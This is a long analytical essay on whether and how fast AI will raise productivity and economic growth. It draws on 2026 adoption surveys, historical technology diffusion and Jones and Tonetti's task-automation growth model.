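Using AI for more tasks does not necessarily raise output, since some could be Cadillac tasks. Startups also have few old systems and established jobs to change, so researchers would have to run the experiment at large insurers to find out whether the same help would work there.

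### National productivity

US labor productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, and Syverson calculates that it has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than at the old rate.

The faster growth began too early to support Anthropic's corrected estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 points a year, even though the difference of 0.7 percentage points falls within that range. It started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when spending on AI was still small. Syverson points out that workers had been changing jobs and founding businesses at a higher rate since the pandemic, which fits the timing better. In a Federal Reserve staff paper using evidence up to about June 2026, Carollo and colleagues also attribute the pickup mostly to causes older than generative AI. They found that most firms still used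 AI lightly or not at all.

Productivity growth has not clearly sped up since then. Productivity rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Together, the two figures imply that growth averaged only about 1.6 percent a year in the three quarters before. Manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

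These figures can test only the largest forecasts, since Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.07 points a year would be too small to show up in them. Anthropic's uncorrected 1.8 points, added to the 1.5 percent annual growth of the 2010s, would give 3.3 percent a year, well above what the US has achieved so far. The economy might still reach that rate later, since the 1.8 points are an average over ten years.

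Large gains in one occupation can also be hard to see in national averages. Computer and mathematical workers make up about 3.4 percent of US employment. If they earned average wages and labor received 57 percent of national income, their work would account for about 1.9 percent of GDP. A 50 percent increase in their productivity would then raise GDP by about 1 percent. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3 points a year, much less than growth usually changes from one quarter to the next. These workers earn more than average, so the true effect would be larger, but still hard to see.

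Comparing industries should make such gains easier to find. Syverson measured how much each sector's contribution to productivity growth changed between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. The change tended to be larger in sectors where more firms had adopted AI by 2025, but the relationship is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since its productivity growth sped up a lot although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance.

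Syverson warns against simply dropping the sector that doesn't fit. The dates are also a problem, since almost half of 2019–2025 had passed before ChatGPT existed. The sectors that use AI the most (information, finance and professional services) could have done well during the pandemic because their staff could work from home. A comparison starting in 2023 would be a better test of generative AI, though with fewer years of data.

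### Telling the explanations apart

An ordinary comparison between firms with and without AI cannot show whether a small gain is due to weak AI or slow reorganization. In the claims office, AI alone added no files, the new sign-off rule alone added 2, and both together added 14. Researchers who compared only offices that kept the old rule would find that AI added nothing, and might conclude that the model was too weak. An experiment would need four groups of offices: one with only AI, one with only the new rule, one with both and one with neither.

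Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Slow reorganization | Among firms with the same AI, those that get help redesigning their work produce more |
| Weak AI | Firms produce more when they switch to a better model and change nothing else |
| Mismeasurement | Firms settle more claims or do better work, but official productivity doesn't rise; or staff spend much of their time on redesign |
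| Too little time | More people use AI, and use it more, each year, and firms' gains grow with it |

Whether the evidence shows that AI is weak depends on the standard used. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But a forecast based on exposure requires only that someone with AI can do certain tasks in half the time, and a model that falls short of Epoch's standard can still make that possible.

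In a larger test, MIT researchers had people with relevant job experience grade the output of 40 language models on text-based tasks from many occupations. According to Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, between 47 and 73 percent of the answers were good enough to use without editing, depending on the type of job. At those rates, someone still has to check everything, which limits how far a firm can redesign its work. An insurer can't pay claims automatically if a quarter of the decisions need correcting. Weak AI and slow reorganization therefore overlap as explanations, because some redesigns make sense only once the AI is reliable enough.

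Mismeasurement is easiest to test for where output is simple to count. In the customer-support study, researchers counted resolved problems, so the measured gain did not depend on prices or on how accountants treat training. Researchers could also count settled claims or medical scans. Gains would be much harder to measure in legal advice or teaching, where AI might improve the quality of the work without changing the number of cases or lessons.

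The explanation that too little time has passed is the hardest to test, because the AI keeps changing. Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists behind the executive survey, told Yicai that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. By that standard, weak figures in 2026 are no surprise. But if a firm that adopted AI in 2023 outperforms its competitors by 2028, the gain could come from having had five years to reorganize or from using much better models than it started with. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare it with similar firms that first adopted AI in 2028 and use the same models.

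## Dating the gains: adoption and reorganization time

In a growth forecast, the timing of AI's gains matters as much as their size. Suppose AI eventually makes an economy 15 percent more productive. If the gain arrives over 10 years, it adds about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. If it takes 40 years, it adds only 0.35 points a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics.

### The shape of the path

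Both figures spread the gain evenly. In practice, a technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms adopt it. A common formula for this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

share of the gain that has arrived by year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the year by which half the gain has arrived, and k sets how steep the curve is. With m = 10 and k = 0.44, 10 percent of the gain has arrived by year 5 and 90 percent by year 15.

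Spending on reorganization also lowers measured productivity at first, as in the productivity J-curve. Suppose an insurer expecting to gain $1 million a year spends $1 million on reorganization in each of the two years before the gain begins, and other firms spend in the same proportion. The table shows how many percentage points the same 15 percent gain adds to annual growth under these assumptions.

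| Years | Even spread over 20 years | S-shaped path | S-shaped path with reorganization cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 6–10 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 11–15 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 16–20 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the last column, AI adds nothing to measured growth for five years and later adds about twice the even rate. An economist who checked in year 5 could not tell this path from one where AI never becomes useful. If every stage took twice as long, the flat period would last ten years and the later growth rates would be half as high.

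### What steam, electricity and computers added to growth

Forecasters who want a realistic timescale usually turn to earlier technologies. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares three of them using roughly the same method. For each, it adds up the contributions from investment in the new equipment, from rising productivity in the industries that made or ran it, and, for electricity, from spillovers to the industries that used it.

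| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity (US) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 alone | 0.98 |
| Computers and communications (US) | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

James Watt invented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British growth for the next sixty years. Most of the 0.26 points it added to growth later came from railways. Water power long remained cheaper for most users, and the capital cost of a steam engine did not fall between 1800 and about 1840. Steam's long delay is therefore better evidence about the price of power than about how long firms need to reorganize. Economic historians have a similar dispute about electrification.

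Crafts also gives a reason for delay that is separate from reorganization, which is that new equipment starts out as a tiny part of the economy. Between 1974 and 1990, the stock of computer hardware in the US grew by 29 percent a year. But income from computers was only about 1 percent of national income, so this growth added 0.29 percentage points a year to economic growth. He concludes that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon.

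Electricity's figure for the 1920s is the least secure in the table. About 0.7 of its 0.98 points are spillovers, which Crafts took from David and Wright's work on factories. Bakker and colleagues later estimated the spillovers at 0.16 points, which would reduce the total to about 0.4. The comparison also favors computers a little, because US statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody had done this for steam engines or motors. Crafts calculates that the adjustment adds almost 0.2 points to the computer figures before 1995.

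### Are the delays getting shorter?

Steam took about 60 years from Watt's engine to the railway age. Electricity took 36 years from the first factory motors to the boom that began in 1919, and computers took 24 years from the first microprocessor, in 1971, to the boom that began in 1995. If the delays keep shortening, AI might need only ten or fifteen years, though the pattern may not hold.

But the trend depends on when we start counting. Companies could buy computers in the early 1950s. Counting from then, the delay was more than 40 years, longer than electricity's. Even without this problem, three delays of random length would be in descending order one time in six. All three technologies are also famous because they eventually produced gains, so we can't learn from them how often a technology with weak early figures ends up disappointing. Adding the French cotton mills as a fourth case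 would not help much, since nobody knows when each mill's gains began.

These cases do show that an important technology can add little to growth for decades. They cannot establish how long AI will take.

A much larger sample exists for the narrower question of how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed a way to estimate this lag in 2010. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended it to 25 major technologies from the past two centuries and 139 countries. The average lag was 42 years. Lags have shortened over time, most of all in the countries that used to wait longest.

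A forecaster can't simply apply this trend to AI's gains, because the lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, whether or not many people use it. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity of use separately and find that the gap between rich and poor countries has widened, even though new technologies now reach them at almost the same time.

AI seems to be following the same pattern. People in most of the world could use a chatbot soon after its release, so most of the remaining delay is in how much they use it. In its March report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person had increased their share of the total from 45 to 48 percent. Within the US, low-use states were still catching up, but more slowly than before. Anthropic now estimates that states will reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate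 of two to five.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Surveys can count an insurer as an AI user whether one employee opened a chatbot last week or the whole claims department has reorganized around AI. It helps to distinguish between any use, frequent use and redesigned work.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 percent. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

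Large firms are well ahead in adopting AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculates a recent average adoption rate of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees. He also reports that an executive order has since made the Census Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its survey question, so later figures may not be comparable.

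British figures are similar. The Office for National Statistics found that AI use among businesses with at least 10 employees rose from around 12 percent in September 2023 to around 35 percent in June 2026. Separately, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,503 businesses by telephone. Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026) reports that this survey found use had doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent.

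The US figures collected since the survey question changed fit an S-curve with k of about 0.5. On that curve, half of US firms would use AI by the end of 2028, and adoption would take about nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, close to the path in the first table. But this extrapolates from less than a year of data and assumes that almost every firm will eventually use AI. The curve also dates only when firms first use AI, not when the gains follow.

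Frequent use is much less common. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 117,000 responses to extra questions in the Census survey. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted responded, so the true figures could differ if AI users were more or less willing to answer than other firms.

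Counts of users and tasks can overstate how much workers use AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but that total includes students and people who use it for personal tasks. Anthropic found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of jobs. A task can count toward this figure even if few of the workers who do it use Claude. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, avoided this problem by asking American workers which of their own tasks they use AI for. They found some use in a wide range of occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers used it.

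Redesigned work is the hardest to measure. The Census survey now asks about changes to workflows and training (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Bonney and colleagues found that 66 percent of firms with AI used it only to assist people with tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Among 1,320 small British businesses, 21 percent used AI regularly, but only 6 percent had made it part of daily work across the business (SME Web, *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*). A forecaster who fits an S-curve to the 24.6 percent is therefore dating a step that comes years before most of the gain.

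### The case for a short delay

AI needs no new factory buildings, and most offices already have the computers to run it. Someone still has to connect it to a firm's records and procedures, but one company can sometimes do this for thousands of others.

Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software sellers use to run their businesses, giving small sellers ready-to-use tools. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adopting AI raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent compared with similar sellers who did not adopt it. Adopters also spent less staff time on each order. A second method, meant to address the possibility that ambitious sellers might have adopted AI first and grown anyway, confirmed the result. These firms did not need decades to benefit, although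 higher sales are not the same as higher productivity.

New firms can also start without old processes to undo. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the executive survey, found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. AI may also do some of the reorganizing itself. An agent that could read an insurer's procedures and write the software to connect its departments might need much less time than the one to three years that ERP systems took.

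Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that if AI could learn a job as a new employee does, companies would take it on even faster than they take on people. Companies hire strangers all the time and get useful work out of them within months. On this view, slow uptake mostly shows that AI still lacks abilities that matter at work, and the delay could be short once it has them.

### The case for a long delay

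The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread no faster than people, organizations and institutions can change, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Like Catalini and colleagues, Frey (2026) thinks in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that the need to check AI's work will limit the gains, especially where someone is accountable for the result. He calls this the verification tax. AI can be wrong in ways that look plausible, whereas a spreadsheet can pass on a bad number but doesn't make up the arithmetic.

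One of Frey's examples is Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, which filed an emergency court motion containing citations that AI had made up. The opposing lawyers caught the errors. Frey expects such mistakes to do more damage as AI agents begin to move money and file paperwork on their own. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, leaving fewer people who have learned to check AI's work. He thinks AI's benefits will stay limited until regulators, insurers, courts and compliance departments have adapted, which takes longer than releasing a new model.

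Firms also differ in how ready they are to adopt AI. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, found that good management in British firms was more strongly correlated with AI use than with the use of other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets were especially likely to use AI. If badly managed firms have to improve their management before they can adopt AI, cheaper AI will not speed up their adoption much. But the correlation may only mean that well-managed firms try new things sooner.

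*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), draws a related distinction between the cost of running AI and the fixed cost of connecting it reliably to a firm's own systems. The running cost is falling and fairly easy to observe, while the fixed cost is often high and nobody observes it directly. A forecaster who follows only the price of AI could therefore date the gains too early.

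### Missing abilities or slow institutions?

AI struggles with tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and never write down. An experienced claims handler, for example, may know which garages pad their invoices. Patel would say that AI lacks the ability to learn this, while Narayanan and Kapoor would see it as a reason organizations need time. The difference affects when to expect the gains, because an AI that learned on the job could remove this obstacle quickly, but it would not change who is liable for a wrongly refused claim.

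Bick and colleagues find that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure scores predict, while people with a lot of autonomy tend to use it more. This fits the institutional explanation, since a clerk may need permission to put customer data into a chatbot and a consultant may not. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers use AI less partly because of compliance and privacy rules, and partly because their technology skills are modest. Patel could reply that the scores exaggerate what AI can do in clerical jobs, where workers spend much of their time on tasks like chasing missing documents.

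Frey's argument about checking AI's work is strong for law and medicine, but part of his evidence is out of date. He cites METR's first trial, but the programmers who returned for the second were probably faster with AI, even though they still had to review its code. Better models can reduce the time people spend checking AI's work even if the law doesn't change.

The Chinese sellers are also a favorable case for the optimists, because a clumsy product description does a seller little harm and the platform had already standardized how every shop works. A hospital has neither advantage. A new insurer may have no old processes, but it still needs a license and enough capital to pay claims.

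Danish firms fall somewhere in between. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed firms that first used AI in 2023. Relative to earlier trends, employment at these firms was 6 percent lower than at other firms after two years, and 11 percent lower by late 2025. The whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people. This suggests that the small firms began to reorganize within a couple of years, though the study does not show whether they produced as much as before.

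A single date for the whole economy is therefore probably a mistake. Suppose that 5 points of the 15 percent gain come from work like online selling and software and arrive over 5 years, while the other 10 come from work like medicine and insurance and arrive over 25. AI would add 1.4 points a year for the first five years and 0.4 points a year for the next twenty. A forecaster who saw only the early years would think the short-delay side was right.

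### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

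| Prediction | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
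| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment (most forecasters) | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own. But he is open about his misses, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may turn out too high. The general finding also doesn't depend on one test. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

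These misses are good evidence against forecasts that assume AI's abilities will improve slowly or not at all, as some of the GDP estimates do, but much weaker evidence about economy-wide productivity. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which may be more or less than they gain from it. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so $100 billion is less than 0.1 percent of it. Even if customers gained five dollars for every dollar they spent, the total gain would be under half a percent of world output.

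The forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP were right, but so far we can infer little from this about the size of the eventual gain. A 15 percent gain also adds nothing for the first five years if it follows the S-shaped path with a reorganization cost.

A forecaster who underestimated how fast AI would improve should bring forward the date when AI can do the work, but estimate separately how long firms then need to reorganize. Suppose AI will be good enough in 2027 instead of 2030, and firms need ten years after that to get the full 15 percent gain. The gain is then complete in 2037 instead of 2040, and average growth from 2026 onward rises from 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points a year. This is a much smaller correction than Todd's table might seem to call for. It would be larger if better AI also shortened the ten years, for example because its work needed fewer checks.

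The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under 0.5 points a year. They may be underestimating AI, as most people have. But they are also predicting how fast their own firms will change, and none of the forecasts that Todd scored were about that.

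## Moving from a one-time gain to a growth rate

AI could make an economy much richer without making it grow faster for long. Suppose again that AI makes an economy 15 percent more productive over ten years, and that output would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year. Growth rises to about 3.4 percent for those ten years and then returns to 2 percent, but people remain 15 percent richer than they would have been.

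A forecaster who sees 3.4 percent growth for a decade may assume it will continue. The table compares the two cases, with starting output set to 1.

| Year | No AI | One-time gain of 15% | Growth stays at 3.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| 30 | 1.81 | 2.08 | 2.75 |

The last two columns are identical in year 10, so you can't tell from that year's output alone which path the economy is on. Growth stays higher only if new gains keep arriving. A claims office whose AI already drafts every letter, for example, can't make the same saving again next year. The new gains must come either from firms automating more of the tasks that people still do, or from AI speeding up invention so that machines improve faster than before.

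Even steady automation may only keep growth at its current rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Growth might have slowed without these inventions, and AI may just be the next one that keeps it at 2 percent. He considers this pessimistic but possible.

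### Why the share of automated tasks is a poor guide

The share of tasks that machines can do is not a reliable guide to how close an economy is to rapid growth, as an extreme case shows. Suppose AI makes a share s of all tasks infinitely productive, every task has equal weight, and σ is 0.5, so that tasks are complements. If workers on the remaining tasks keep doing the same work as before, the complementarity formula gives output 1/(1−s) times its original level.

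If the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1−s) times as much labor, and output rises by that factor a second time.

| Share of tasks automated | Freed workers do nothing else | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Output × 2 | Output × 4 |
| 90% | Output × 10 | Output × 100 |
| 99% | Output × 100 | Output × 10,000 |

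Even before anyone moves, output doubles each time the share of tasks that people still do halves. Automating the first 50 percent of tasks doubles output, and so does going from 98 to 99 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by ten, so a small difference between two high estimates of the share of tasks AI can do implies a large difference in output.

Moving the workers matters as much as the automation, and it matters more when σ is lower. If σ is 0.3 and AI takes over 90 percent of tasks, the automation alone multiplies output by 2.7, and moving the workers multiplies it by a further 10. A forecaster who assumes that the workers move also assumes that somebody retrains them and redesigns their jobs.

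Jones and Tonetti apply the first kind of calculation, in which no workers move to other work, to software. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If the tasks that software does today became infinitely productive, the US would be about 2 percent richer with σ at 0.5, and less than 1 percent richer with σ at 0.3. Finding other work for the programmers could add perhaps another 2 percent. These estimates are a reason not to infer an economic boom from how well AI writes code, but they leave out tasks that people do now and better software could take over.

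Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of labor income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they find that GDP rises by only 18 percent.

That figure is far too low as a long-run estimate, because it assumes that half of the workforce finds no other work. If those workers took the same kinds of jobs as the other half, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. Once firms had also doubled their equipment to match, the gain would be about 140 percent. Most of the eventual benefit of automating office work would come from office workers moving to other jobs.

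### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti mainly aim to measure how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, producing anything requires a fixed list of tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each one. Firms use whichever is cheaper, so they automate a task once machines have improved enough, relative to their cost, to do it for less than a worker.

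At that moment the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterward, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the worker would not have. TFP therefore grows by:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and every other source of productivity, such as higher quality. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the March 2026 draft estimates the baseline at no more than −0.1 percent a year. Capital's share averaged 35 percent, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these account for TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year.

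Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because most studies find that capital and labor are complements. They also cite the fall in computers' share of income from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If tasks were easy to substitute, firms would have shifted so much work to computers that their share would have risen.

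No statistical agency records which tasks are automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade.

| Year | Share of tasks automated | Share still done by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% |
| 1975 | 55% | 45% |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% |

Firms automated a fairly steady 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and this is the rate that matters for growth. Automation seems to slow down in the middle column because the increases shrink from 22 points to 17 and then 9.

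To measure how much continued automation contributed to growth, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if it had stopped in 1950. In this scenario, machines improve as fast as they actually did, but firms can use them only for tasks they had already automated. Those tasks become so cheap that further improvements add little to output, and the slow tasks that people do limit growth. TFP growth falls by 1.0 percentage point a year, or 87 percent. In the industries where they stop automation in 1987 instead, TFP growth falls by 20 percent in computer manufacturing, 50 percent in retail and 57 percent in car making.

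The 87 percent figure depends on the assumption that inventors would have improved the same machines at the same pace even if there had been no new tasks to use them on, which is doubtful. It also depends on σ and falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1.

ChatGPT's estimates matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half of the estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the baseline could be as high as 1.1 of the 1.2 points. Nearly all of the growth might then have come from other sources, such as better organization. The calculation is a plausible account of how automation drives growth, but it can't show how much of the growth came from machines and how much from the way firms arranged work around them.

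### How fast the remaining tasks would have to go

The historical model also gives a rough way to check a growth forecast. If the baseline stays near zero and capital's share of income is stable, output per person grows at about x/(1−σ), where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. The table shows the x required for different growth rates when σ is 0.3.

| Growth in output per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for people's share of tasks to halve |
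|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 5% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 10% | 7% | 10 years |
| 30% | 21% | 3 years |

Growth of 4 to 5 percent, which Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, would require automation at roughly twice its historical pace. Growth of 30 percent, as in Aschenbrenner's essay, would require firms to keep halving the work left to people about every three years.

All these rates assume that the freed workers move to the remaining tasks immediately. If they didn't move at all, automating 7 percent of the remaining tasks a year would add about 3 percent to growth instead of 10.

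### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines lead firms to automate more tasks, which raises output. A fixed share of output funds research, so higher output produces more ideas and then more automation. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still do slow it down.

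In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, matching the record of the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040, and keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop describing a real economy before then.

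The second simulation is more a thought experiment than a forecast. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, but US labor productivity has grown by only about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022.

The results of both simulations also depend on whether some tasks will always need people. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, but if machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the first simulation, these paths look the same for the next 75 years, so evidence from the next few decades might not show which path the economy is on.

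Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. They analyze the middle case, in which people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

The first simulation has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent a year, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.98 would give 49 percent. Nobody can measure the effect of ideas on machines precisely enough to choose between these values, so the model is of little use for forecasting the very long run. Its prediction of a slow start is more robust, since it depends on the large amount of work that people still do.

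### How the numbers have changed

Jones and Tonetti warned in March that their numbers might change, and the numbers had already changed a lot. In their January draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people and other sources of productivity combined. A February summary of their talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation, compared with 87 percent in March. Jones's February slides put income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend, compared with 13 percent in March.

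Later versions of Jones and Tonetti's paper seem to have a lower σ. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, reports a σ of 0.2 and growth reaching 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research on November 23, 2026.

A day later, Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quoted a result from their work. Making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, but making them ten times less productive immediately cuts output by 68 percent. The complementarity formula gives a 68 percent fall when σ is 0.2 but only a 39 percent fall when σ is 0.3, so 0.2 fits the newer result better.

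Under the March method, automation would account for somewhere between 57 and 87 percent of past TFP growth if σ were 0.2 and nothing else changed. A forecaster should probably treat the 87 percent as one result from a range and give more weight to the slow acceleration, which appears in the January, February and March versions.

Neely's example also matters for firms that reorganize. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks sooner, because damage to one essential task can stop all the others. An insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI, and whose staff have forgotten how to settle claims by hand, could lose more from a bad software update than one that uses AI only to draft letters.

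### Models in which growth explodes

Other economic models reach much faster growth, but the difference is smaller than it looks. In the 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones also treat AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve", but also showed that it can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones co-wrote both this chapter and the newer paper.

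Jones and Tonetti place Epoch AI's GATE, an online tool for exploring automation scenarios, in the same group. GATE and similar models allow explosive growth because in them AI takes over research as well as ordinary production.

When machines can do every task, the number of workers no longer limits output. Firms can use part of what machines produce to build more machines, so the stock of machines grows at a rate of:

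share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, produces 0.4 units of output a year per unit of capital, and loses 5 percent of its capital a year to wear. The capital stock would then grow by 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, which is an ordinary rate. If machines became twice as productive, it would grow by 11 percent a year, and if they became four times as productive, by 27 percent. Growth becomes explosive because machines increase in both number and productivity, and a shortage of workers doesn't limit output.

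| Assumption about the tasks people do | What happens to growth |
|---|---|
| Some always need people | It may speed up for decades, then falls to the rate at which people improve |
| They shrink toward zero but never disappear | It settles at a steady rate or explodes, depending on Φ |
| Machines take over all of them, including research | It explodes |

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether and when machines will be able to do the last tasks. In the version of his essay published in summer 2026, Jones writes that growth could pass 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links. He has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, which first approached him after he finished the essay.

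### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, calls Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting very reasonable but doubts it will change any optimist's mind about AI. He objects that new ideas in their model improve machines by the same proportion at every task, whereas companies would direct their research at the bottleneck tasks, where a breakthrough is worth the most.

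Manufacturers have always tried to automate their most expensive work, and people's share of tasks still shrank by only about 1.7 percent a year. That historical rate already reflects the incentive to direct research where it is most profitable. The objection would change the forecast only if AI made bottlenecks easier to solve than they used to be, not just more profitable to solve.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do a task, besides people and machines. Firms could add them as fast as they could buy computing power. But the model already includes machines that can do tasks, and a digital worker is one of these. The change matters only if AI can do many tasks that older machines couldn't, or if firms can add AI much faster than ordinary equipment.

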